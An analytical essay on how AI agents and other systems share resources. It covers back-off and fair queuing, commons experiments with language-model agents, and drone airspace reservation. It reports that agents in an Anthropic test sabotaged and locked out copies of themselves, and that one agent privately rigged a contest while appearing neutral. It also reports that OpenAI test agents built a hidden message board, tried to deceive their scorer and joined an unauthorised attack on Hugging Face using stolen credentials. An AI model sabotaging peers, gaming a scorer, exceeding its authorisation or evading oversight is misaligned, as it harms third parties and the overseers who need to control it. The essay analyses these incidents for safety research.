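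Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents reasoning similarly about the same recent history. But the scoring may explain much of the result, because the agents were told to maximise their own points, not to prevent overloads. With three agents and one place, requesting scores better than staying out until each agent requests half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds. The smaller models may therefore have behaved much like ordinary selfish players. The larger models did worse than that, but the two groups' experiments also differed in other ways.

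### Back-off and fair queuing

Ethernet and Wi-Fi handle collisions with random back-off. A device whose attempt fails waits a random time before trying again, and after each further failure it draws that time from a longer range. If 30 agents collide, each picks one of the next two slots, so about 15 land in each and collide again. They then pick from four slots, then eight, sixteen and thirty-two. With 32 slots, each agent tries in a given slot with probability 1/32, close to the ideal of 1/30. If all 30 are still waiting by then, about 12 will have a slot to themselves. No agent needs to know how many others there are, because repeated failures slow them all down to roughly the right rate.

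The waiting times have to come from a random number generator. If the agents choose their own, many may wait exactly a minute and return at the same time, much as 18 of them chose the same branch name.

Random back-off also works only if the agents follow the rules. Suppose 29 agents try with probability 1/30, but the thirtieth tries in every slot. It succeeds whenever all the others are silent, which is 37% of the time. That is 30 times its previous rate, and the other 29 get nothing. If a second agent does the same, no agent gets anything. An agent told to get its own jobs through therefore has a reason to cheat, and if the others are copies of it, they may well cheat too. A single operator can prevent this by making all its agents submit jobs through a program that enforces the waits. If the agents belong to different operators, the server would have to enforce the waits.

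Fair queuing removes the reason to flood the queue. The server keeps a separate line for each agent and takes one job from each line in turn, so an agent that sends a thousand requests only makes its own line longer. If ten agents always have jobs waiting, each gets a tenth of the turns, however often it polls. If some jobs take much longer than others, the server can divide machine time equally among the agents instead of counting jobs.

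This works even if the agents are greedy, but the server has to know whose agents they are. An agent that starts nine subagents, each with its own line, gets ten turns per round instead of one. A safer design gives each operator one line and lets it divide its turns among its agents. The server also needs a limit on how many requests it will accept from anyone, since even rejecting 2.4 million requests takes work. Equal turns aren't always desirable, because a hospital's urgent job would wait behind a hobbyist's unless the server's owner gave it more weight or sold priority, perhaps by auction.

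Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and the model. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an essay about the report, instead recommends request quotas and back-off intervals that the agents cannot change. Such fixed limits seem clearly better for a job queue. An agreement to poll once a minute leaves every agent with the same incentive to poll faster, whereas fair queuing removes that incentive with little overhead. A forum could still be useful for sharing information the server lacks, such as whether two agents have submitted the same job.

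### Agents that can discuss a shared resource

Experiments with shared natural resources give another reason not to rely on a forum. Piatti and colleagues introduced the best-known of these, GovSim, in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes its fishing version, in which language-model agents decide simultaneously how much to catch and then talk freely before the next round. The game lasts 12 simulated months unless the stock collapses first.

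Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and trying to take the same catch the next month empties the lake. This is worse than a flooded queue, where new slots keep opening even if the agents wasted the earlier ones.

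*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource, mostly because the others couldn't reason about the long-term effects of their catch. Later results are mixed on whether better reasoning helps. The same paper reports that Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got better results by making agents consider future consequences explicitly. It also reports that in a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, where agents could pay to punish one another, reasoning models avoided paying and took advantage of the others more often. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

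These findings are compatible. An agent that thinks ahead may realise that overfishing will ruin the lake, but it may also realise that it can profit from everyone else's restraint. Greed is unlikely to be the whole problem, however. Yuan and colleagues' prompt gave agents a way to divide the catch but no new motive for restraint. In GovSim, the group's total gain with this prompt was 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

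In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five GovSim agents could also propose laws as computer code and vote on them, and the software enforced whatever passed. A law could fine agents for catching too much, move resources between them or expel a member. In the harshest version, the fishery could not support all five agents, and they wrote laws that would have saved the group but voted them down. Longer reasoning and a treasury stocked in advance both helped somewhat.

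Some of those laws expelled members, and a group may reasonably refuse to save itself that way. But the experiment also shows that agents can devise an effective rule and not adopt it. The owner of a job queue avoids this problem by imposing the rule.

### Three orders for one server

In Anthropic's other test, three copies of a model had orders to migrate the same backend (the part of a web service that runs on a server) from Python, one to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the backend ran on a fourth, and at first none knew about the others. An episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each of six Claude models.

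An agent that installs its Rust version and later finds a Go version in its place might guess that a colleague has different orders. Instead, agents running on every model quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage each other. They had administrator rights on the server, which they used to cut off each other's access and shut down each other's programs. Some also disguised their own code. The episodes ended in one of four ways:

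| Outcome | What it means | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | About 60% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to continue | Some runs |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution | 98% of runs with Mythos 5 |
| No settlement | The conflict is still going after four hours | Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

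The 60% figure comes from Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*. The other figures come from Anthropic, which also reports that Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of their runs within two hours.

Mythos 5's 98% is about 118 of 120 episodes, and it reflects only how they ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force more quickly. It is also unclear how Mythos 5 would behave towards other models, since each agent was dealing with two copies of itself. Copies may find it easier to guess each other's intentions and accept each other's arguments.

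The test also does not show how often such conflicts occur. Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the researchers wrote the contradictory orders themselves. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that agents with contradictory orders seldom also have full control of the server.

### A contest that Rust was likely to win

In many truces, the agents sensibly apologised in notes attached to their changes, removed their malicious code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, they settled the matter themselves by holding a contest in which they would compare the application's performance in each language and give the server to the winner.

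In one of these episodes, the Rust agent looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and noted that it should not appear to be picking a metric that favoured it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and abandoned their users' orders.

Measuring performance is reasonable, and an open contest is better than a lockout, but the users may have chosen their languages for reasons other than speed. If the user who asked for TypeScript has a team that knows no Rust, a faster Rust backend is useless to them. The losing agents ran on the same model as the winner, so they presumably also knew that Rust programs tend to be fast. They may have agreed to the contest because they put ending the conflict ahead of carrying out their orders, or they may not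 have thought about who would win.

*The Agents Called a Truce* describes this as a successful truce but a failed delegation, because the agents made a decision that belonged to their users. That seems right. Only one language could replace Python on that server, so at least two users had to be disappointed, whether by force, by truce or by a manager's decision, and the number of disappointed users therefore isn't the problem. The contest did less damage than a lockout and left the losers able to explain what had happened.

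Nobody with authority chose the winner. The users might have agreed on TypeScript within minutes if they had known about the conflict. A contest also rewards the agent that is best at proposing criteria, regardless of whose need is greatest. It even resembles collusion, since the agents cooperate at the expense of people outside their agreement. It is less serious than collusion if each losing agent promptly tells its user that it has stopped and why, and if the user can reopen the question. It would be much worse if a losing agent reported its task as finished without mentioning the conflict. This is a realistic worry, because the agents in Xie and colleagues' tests often left a conflict out of their final message.

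### When agents should ask a human

Agents can't refer every dispute to a person. Nobody could rule on each of 2.4 million requests to a job queue, but the server's owner can choose a rule for them in advance. Agents can also reasonably settle questions of timing or method among themselves if every operator still gets what they asked for. For example, three agents that need to restart the same server can agree on an order.

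The migration is different because any settlement means somebody's order fails. An agent should stop and ask, unless its operator has already said what to do (for example, "use Rust unless another team objects"). Asking does little harm here, because the Python version was there before the agents arrived. They could leave it running and keep their own versions on their own machines while they wait for an answer. If the conflict has already taken the service down, an agent should be able to restore the last working version without waiting for permission.

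The agents need to ask someone with authority over all three orders, such as a manager or the server's owner, and explain the conflict. An agent that asks only its own user may just be told to carry on. If the users work for different firms, the server's owner may be the only person with that authority.

The test gives little reason to trust agents to ask at the right moment. Some of the older models' agents were still fighting after four hours, and some Mythos agents used force before they sought a truce. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore recommends that the system itself halt the work when it detects contradictory instructions or repeated overwriting, and that worker agents have no administrator rights. Both measures are necessary because an agent without those rights could not lock the others out, but could still replace their versions if it had permission to install its own.

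It is hard to decide what should trigger a halt. Cursor's old SQLite swarm had more merge conflicts than any person could have reviewed, but its agents shared a goal and needed a better way to merge their work. A useful trigger would ignore most such conflicts and fire when the same files keep switching back and forth between agents with different orders.

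## The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic gave its agents a queue or a server to share and watched how they dealt with one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because nobody had authorised the agents to cooperate, they had no rules for doing so and invented their own.

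The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They work for METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a known flaw in a program, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. Each had its own sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the others, but they all installed software through one internal service. Some agents found they could leave text there for others to read.

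Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks posted a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that came across the board reasoned, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents had used an earlier message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left a note on 12 May asking for a missing file, and other agents later began leaving notes too. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the service brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes. The leaders who handled the outage didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had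 a new board a day later.

### Who assigned the work

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task found the board. It had a much larger budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The successor chose to delegate, sending hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other agents began to coordinate the attack. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received a task that traced back to the successor. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 50%. The 10% figure is rough because it compares counts from two different methods of recognising an assignment.

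The successor therefore had a lot of influence but little control. Other agents sent roughly nine in ten assignments, and it could not make others accept the ones it sent. Cursor's planners, by contrast, were their workers' only source of tasks.

Some of the work required experiments that could ruin the participating agents' own runs. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours, until another pressed it to keep its promise. The first agent reasoned that the information would be valuable to many others and apparently agreed.

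Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents free-riding on each other's work, which is surprising given what happened in the job queue and the fishing games. This is probably because the agents were mostly working on a general method of cheating, which they could share without using it up and which would help every agent that learned it. An agent with an impossible task also gave up little by contributing.

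### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents still had to compete for shared files, running programs and queues, where one agent could easily undo another's work. They developed a small vocabulary for dealing with this:

| Term | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Owner | The agent in charge of a file, a task or a line of work |
| Single writer | Only the owner changes the shared item |
| HOLD | A request that others wait, or a promise by the sender to wait |
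| GO | Permission to proceed |
| VETO | An objection that should block a proposed action |
| STOP | A call to end an action |

Nothing enforced these rules. The board had no moderator, and any agent could post any of these words under any name. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents sent about 3,800 coordination messages, or 6% of the roughly 63,000 messages investigators could classify by content. This category also includes plans and claims to tasks, so there were fewer than 3,800 holds and vetoes.

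Agents often obeyed anyway. During the attack, one agent asked the whole group to HOLD while it prepared the next step. OpenAI quotes another agent's reasoning that it needed to respect this and wait for a GO. In other cases, agents ignored requests. One agent's programs kept posting results to a shared location every few minutes, which blocked another group's queue. The group complained that the agent had "ignored our pause requests".

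Another agent observed that many others were violating a hold and had probably overwhelmed the queue, but it decided to keep waiting. As with random back-off, the agents that obeyed the rule risked losing their place to those that didn't.

Some violations may have been innocent, because an agent can't obey a HOLD that it hasn't read. By the evening of 9 July, listing the messages at the top level of the board produced 14 megabytes of text. One agent responded by creating a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, and this time others copied it. The investigators counted about 19,500 uses of mailboxes by 13 July.

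The agents didn't always consider innocent explanations. One found that something had changed despite its HOLD and concluded that whoever changed it was reckless or malicious. It planned to reverse the change immediately and post a VETO. Anthropic's three agents on one server made a similar assumption about one another. This assumption is dangerous where messages are easy to miss, because two agents that both make it will keep reversing each other's changes.

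### A countdown and a 40-second veto

Like Cursor's locks, a single-writer rule leaves everyone stuck if the owner disappears. This happened to a team that kept a shared file as part of its effort to cheat. Agent B, the file's owner, was the only one supposed to write to it. The file vanished, and B didn't respond to messages.

Agent D had its own copy. It used the time to check that the copy worked, but hesitated to upload it, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D then looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited before making an emergency replacement. Following that example, D announced a countdown. Nobody vetoed, so D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and promised to hold its own writes.

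In the other episode, an agent proposed a higher-stakes action and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. No one replied in the roughly 40 seconds it allowed, and the agent treated the silence as permission.

Both agents relied on silence, but silence is only evidence of consent if the agents that might object have had a chance to read the message. Suppose one agent knows that a proposal is dangerous and checks the board every ten minutes. The chance that it checks during a particular 40-second period is 40/600, or about 7%. If ten agents know of the danger and each checks at its own times, the chance that at least one sees the proposal is

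1 − (1 − 1/15)^10 ≈ 0.50

It would still have to write its objection before the 40 seconds ran out. With a 15-minute countdown, all ten would see the countdown with at least five minutes left to reply.

Wijk and colleagues don't report how long D's countdown lasted, but other facts support its decision. The file was already missing, so waiting had a downside. D had tested its replacement, and B could have overwritten it on returning. The investigators could not identify the action in the 40-second case, so there may have been a reason to hurry, but higher stakes are normally a reason to allow more time.

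For actions that are easy to reverse, it seems reasonable to let an agent proceed unless somebody objects. For anything irreversible, the agent should have to wait for an explicit GO from the owner or a named deputy. This would sometimes delay useful work when both are absent, but a delay is usually better than an irreversible mistake that nobody had time to prevent.

Deadlines can also pressure an agent to act. In an example from OpenAI, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and gave it a hard six-minute deadline, without addressing the first agent's good reason for stopping.

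### Proving who sent an order

Agents also can't rely on a VETO or GO if they can't tell who sent it. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. A different agent worried that impersonation could be deliberate, since anyone could post under any name.

Some agents then started signing their messages. To sign, an agent creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Only the secret key can produce the agent's signature, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. One of them intended to sign only when the stakes were high.

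A signature shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder has any right to give orders, and nobody on the board had settled who did. The scheme also had no independent record of which agent was which, so an impostor could have claimed a name by publishing a key for it first. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

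The signatures came too late to affect the attack much. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. It is therefore unclear how well signing would have worked when the board was busiest.

### When the board became the authority

In one case, the veto system restrained the agents. An agent had gained access to someone's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents on the board to consent or veto. One vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person outside the test, and the first agent obeyed.

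But both agents were using a computer they had no right to use, and the one that vetoed the email had probably joined the attack. The rules governed what agents could do to one another's work, and occasionally to outsiders, but the group set the limits itself. Another agent found credentials for a cloud service and considered itself free to try them, partly because nobody on the board had posted a HOLD.

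A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to report the problem. Others raised their concerns on the board instead.

### Why agents joined the attack

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to get the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the program that marks their answers, would also check how they got each flag. So they tried to deceive the scorer and to alter the records they expected it to read. Wijk and colleagues found only small test alterations in the real records, but can't rule out others.

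The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

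More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. They often recognised that it was outside their task, and one refused because it considered the activity malicious. The attackers obtained credentials and some private data, but none of this could have improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had found a flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

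### How much the investigators could see

OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could study, supplied the data and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They could not test the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

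The first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 captured a little over 90% of the activity on the main board and came from agents responsible for well over 95% of it.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran the remaining 5% or so of the agents involved. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied, so they may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the analysis agents misled them deliberately.

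The figures for the group's size and message volume are fairly reliable, since simple searches can largely establish them. The stories about countdowns and vetoes are less reliable, because each is a single anecdote pieced together from terse and sometimes ambiguous reasoning. They show the kinds of rules the agents used, but not how often the rules worked.

### Impossible tasks, training or peers

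Impossible tasks clearly had something to do with the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to how many there were of each kind, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93/198) / (7/700) ≈ 47

But a hard task wasn't enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198, far more than the 1,200 that used the board. Time may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. An impossible task also gives an agent a reason to look for help, but doesn't explain why it would take orders from strangers.

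OpenAI attributes that to training. It trains models to hand tasks to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply, although such communication did not become more common overall. Training had also rewarded the same model for cheating in other ways.

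This explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own review of its training data, and a rise during training doesn't show which part of the training caused it. A natural test would be to train two otherwise similar models, only one of them with subagents, and see whether both join a board like this one. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay, complains that OpenAI's report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The first complaint seems fair, since outsiders can't assess the explanation without more evidence, but prosaic causes may well be enough to produce an alarming result.

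The agents may also have influenced one another. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that misbehaviour spread through the group this way. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have wanted an excuse more than they needed persuading.

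We can't tell from the 90% participation rate whether agents joined because others had. Most were copies of one model working on similar problems, so some may have made the same choice independently. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after an agent posted that it had confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, but that message gave the others useful information as well as an example to follow. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some agents only the information and telling others that hundreds of peers were also using it.

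The three explanations probably describe different stages. Impossible tasks led agents to look for another way to pass, training made it natural for them to work with any other agents they found, and the board then gave them a common target.

### Agents coordinating across separate tests in Britain

A second incident suggests that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the actions achieved its aim, and AISI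 knows of no resulting harm.

According to Anderson, AISI also reported that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case but says that Anthropic probably trains its models to work with subagents too. If so, the AISI case is consistent with the training explanation but doesn't confirm it.

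Both tests also ran with reduced safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters disabled and open internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software in its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. So neither incident is a good guide to how often ordinary deployed agents would do this.

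### Why safe agents don't guarantee a safe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Anderson argues that the test results may not carry over to groups, because a group can lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group can fail to be corrigible (to accept correction and shutdown) even when each agent in it is corrigible.

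The message board suggests how this could happen. The founder gave its notes to a successor instead of trying to prolong its run, and the work continued. An operator who stopped agents one by one might meet no resistance and still fail to stop the project. The project slowed sharply only when a large share of the agents stopped together.

The incident is weaker evidence that a group of safe agents can become unsafe, because many of these agents were trying to cheat before they met. It is better evidence that a group can do things no single agent could, since some experiments required one agent to end its run so that others could learn from the result. Anderson's other main example is a hacking group that used several Claude agents together in a spying campaign, which Anthropic's safeguards on individual agents failed to prevent. In that case, however, humans had designed the arrangement for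 spying.

Anderson concludes that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individual ones, but warns that the obvious remedies conflict. Agents that readily adopt their peers' goals are easy to recruit into something harmful, while those that refuse all outside influence may ignore legitimate correction or fight over a shared server. On the message board, an agent trained to disregard strangers would have been harder to draw into the attack, but it might also have ignored the veto on the email. It would be better to train agents to distinguish between requests. Waiting when a peer posts HOLD usually does little harm, but a peer's GO should never be enough to authorise something the agent's operator has not allowed.

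## Drone operators sharing airspace by reservation

The agents on the message board made up their rules as they went, and nothing enforced them. Delivery drones also depend on rival companies' software, but their operators accept a set of rules before anyone takes off. Each operator's planning software reserves airspace before each flight. If two plans clash, the one accepted first normally stands and the other has to change.

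### Who manages the airspace

In 2024 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, authorised two delivery companies, Zipline and Wing, to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace around Dallas. The flights stay below 400 feet. The companies keep their drones apart by sharing planned routes and organising flights around one another, under the FAA's oversight but without air traffic controllers. AVweb's *FAA Approves First Commercial Drone Flights Beyond Visual Line Of Sight* quotes an official who called this the first time the agency had recognised a third party to manage interactions between drones. Zipline said it had built its own software to do this, according to DRONELIFE (2024).

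These approvals covered particular companies. A proposed general rule, Part 108, could make such flights routine (Badgi, 2026, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, days before its deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) already sets general rules for zones that member states designate as "U-space". An operator there needs a certified service provider to authorise every flight, though it can become its own provider. F3548, a technical standard from ASTM (2022), specifies how providers should work together.

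Reid and colleagues would call this a federated system, because the rival operators accept common rules but each keeps control of its own drones. The rules don't depend on how an operator's software plans.

### A conflict between two flights

A reservation covers a block of airspace for a period of time. Two reservations conflict only if they overlap in length, width, height and time. In each of these dimensions, reservations that run from *s* to *e* overlap if

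max(*s*_A, *s*_B) < min(*e*_A, *e*_B)

Suppose operator A wants to cross a park from 10:00 to 10:04, and operator B wants to cross the same part of it, at the same height, from 10:03 to 10:06. The later start is 10:03 and the earlier end is 10:04, so the plans overlap for a minute. Under the European rules, the conflict would go roughly as follows:

1. A sends its plan to its provider. The provider asks a shared discovery service about other plans for that airspace, finds nothing in the way and accepts.
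2. B sends its plan to a different provider, which asks the same service and learns of A's flight.
3. B's provider finds the overlap and rejects the request. It may suggest an alternative, such as crossing at 10:04 or flying higher.
4. B files a new plan for 10:04 to 10:07, and its provider accepts.
5. When each drone is ready, its operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation and waits for confirmation before taking off.

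Neither operator has to negotiate, pay or explain why its flight matters.

Both providers could still accept conflicting plans if they checked at the same moment and found the park empty. The discovery service prevents this with version numbers, much as Cursor's second design protected its task list. If another plan arrives during a provider's check, the provider must check again.

### When an emergency flight needs the same space

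Suppose operator C has to fly a defibrillator across the park from 10:02 to 10:05, and the flight counts as a "special operation". The European Commission's rules give special operations priority over ordinary flights, even those requested earlier. Providers process requests of equal priority in order of arrival.

C files last but has priority, so A and B must both give way, A because its flight overlaps with C's until 10:04 and B because its flight overlaps after that. If A's drone is on the ground, A can wait or choose another route. If it is already flying, A's provider can change the authorisation, and A must have contingency measures ready. The article on flight authorisations doesn't specify how a provider should make an accepted flight give way. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, a plan for updating the technical standard, lists priority,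 preemption, negotiation and fairness among its main topics.

A and B then need new times. A booked before B, but unless the providers preserve that order, whichever refiles first gets priority.

### A race between providers

Jessen's *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) simulated such a race on a larger scale. Two providers were serving one city when a public-safety restriction forced all 40 planned flights to replan. At the same time, a drone already in the air could no longer keep to its plan. It had 60 seconds to get a new one accepted before it had to declare a contingency, which could end the flight early.

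When the 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, the slower checks took nearly 30 seconds each. Plans kept changing while the providers were checking them, so they had to start again. This used up almost half of the airborne drone's time, not counting the time needed to calculate a new route and send it to the drone.

Connection speed also affected who could fly. At first, the system always rejected one flight from the first provider, but as Jessen slowed the second provider's connection, that flight became more likely to be accepted. The two providers' flights didn't conflict directly, but one flight can affect another through a third. Suppose X and Z both conflict with Y but not with each other. If Y is accepted first, X and Z are both rejected. If X is accepted first, Y is rejected and Z can fly, so Z's operator benefits when X's provider is fast. An operator could therefore gain by moving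 its servers closer to the discovery service or by attacking a rival's connection.

The simulation covered a single scenario and didn't let providers negotiate or reroute flights, so a real system might work better. Jessen recommends some form of synchronisation or priority. A drone in the air should surely get priority over those on the ground. For drones on the ground, the discovery service could collect requests for ten seconds and draw lots among those that conflict, so that a slightly faster connection would rarely matter.

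### Reservations at road junctions

The same idea appeared earlier in research on driverless cars. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed replacing traffic lights with a program that manages each junction. An approaching car sends the program its size, speed and expected time of arrival. The program divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path to find which tiles it would occupy at each moment. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for that moment, the program refuses the request, and the car slows down and sends a new one.

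In their first simulations, cars couldn't turn or change speed inside the junction. When about one car arrived per second, traffic exceeded the capacity of lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. Reservations on a two-by-two grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. In a fuller simulation with turning cars and three lanes in each direction, the average delay never rose much above a third of a second.

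The lights in this comparison ran on fixed cycles. Lights that adapt to traffic would do better, but the adaptive system Dresner and Stone cite reduces delays by only about 20%, which would leave most of the gap. A bigger limitation is that the cars have to be driverless. With many human drivers, the junction still needs green lights for them, and most of the benefit disappears.

The simulations also exposed a flaw in first come, first served. A car at the back of a lane could reserve tiles that the car at the front needed, then get stuck behind it with a reservation it couldn't use. To prevent this, the program estimates a car's distance from the junction as

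*d* = *v*(*t*_a − *t*)

where *v* is the speed at which the car expects to arrive, *t*_a its arrival time and *t* the current time. After refusing a car, the program also refuses cars farther back in the same lane until one at or ahead of that distance gets a reservation. A refused car has to wait up to half a second before it asks again, a mild form of back-off.

When an emergency vehicle approaches, the program grants reservations only to cars in its lane. If only the ambulance had priority, it could get stuck behind cars that had no permission to move. Emergency vehicles had shorter average delays than other vehicles at every traffic level Dresner and Stone tested.

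### The advantage of booking early

First come, first served is simple and needs no money, but it favours operators that know their plans early. A firm that restocks pharmacies on a timetable can book next week's flights today, while a restaurant can't book a delivery until somebody orders dinner. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) reports that some people in the industry consider the rule fair because everyone has the same chance to be first, but notes that it disadvantages operators with short planning horizons. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites a study in which some fleets could face more delay than others depending on when they filed their plans.

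The rule also rewards excessive booking. An operator that doesn't know whether a customer will want a delivery at ten or eleven can book both. The European article on flight authorisations sets no limit on the number of bookings and no penalty for leaving them unused. With a penalty, an operator gains from a booking only if

*qv* > (1 − *q*)*f*

where *q* is the probability that it will use the slot, *v* is what the slot is worth if used, and *f* is the penalty if not. Without a penalty, any chance of using the slot is enough. If the slot is worth $20 and the penalty is $5, the operator should book only if the chance is above 20%.

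A penalty for unused reservations would be easy to administer in Europe, because operators have to activate each authorisation before take-off, so providers can see which ones went unused. The penalty could be a fine, or operators that waste many slots could lose the right to book far ahead. It shouldn't apply to early cancellations, which free the slot for others, or to flights cancelled because of bad weather, because penalising those would give operators a reason to fly in dangerous conditions.

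Another remedy is to limit the number of bookings. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes a junction protocol in which a car's new request deletes its earlier one, so no car can hold two reservations. A delivery company needs many flights at once, so a drone system could allow one booking per drone at a time, or cap each operator's share of the busiest airspace.

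Regulators could also even out the delays over time. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) suggests adjusting each aircraft's priority between flights based on how far it has had to deviate from its route. Dresner and Stone describe a similar scheme by Balan and Luke, in which cars that have waited longer get shorter delays at later junctions, and say it is reasonably efficient. A restaurant that loses today would then have a better chance next time. However, operators might request routes they expect to lose to build up priority.

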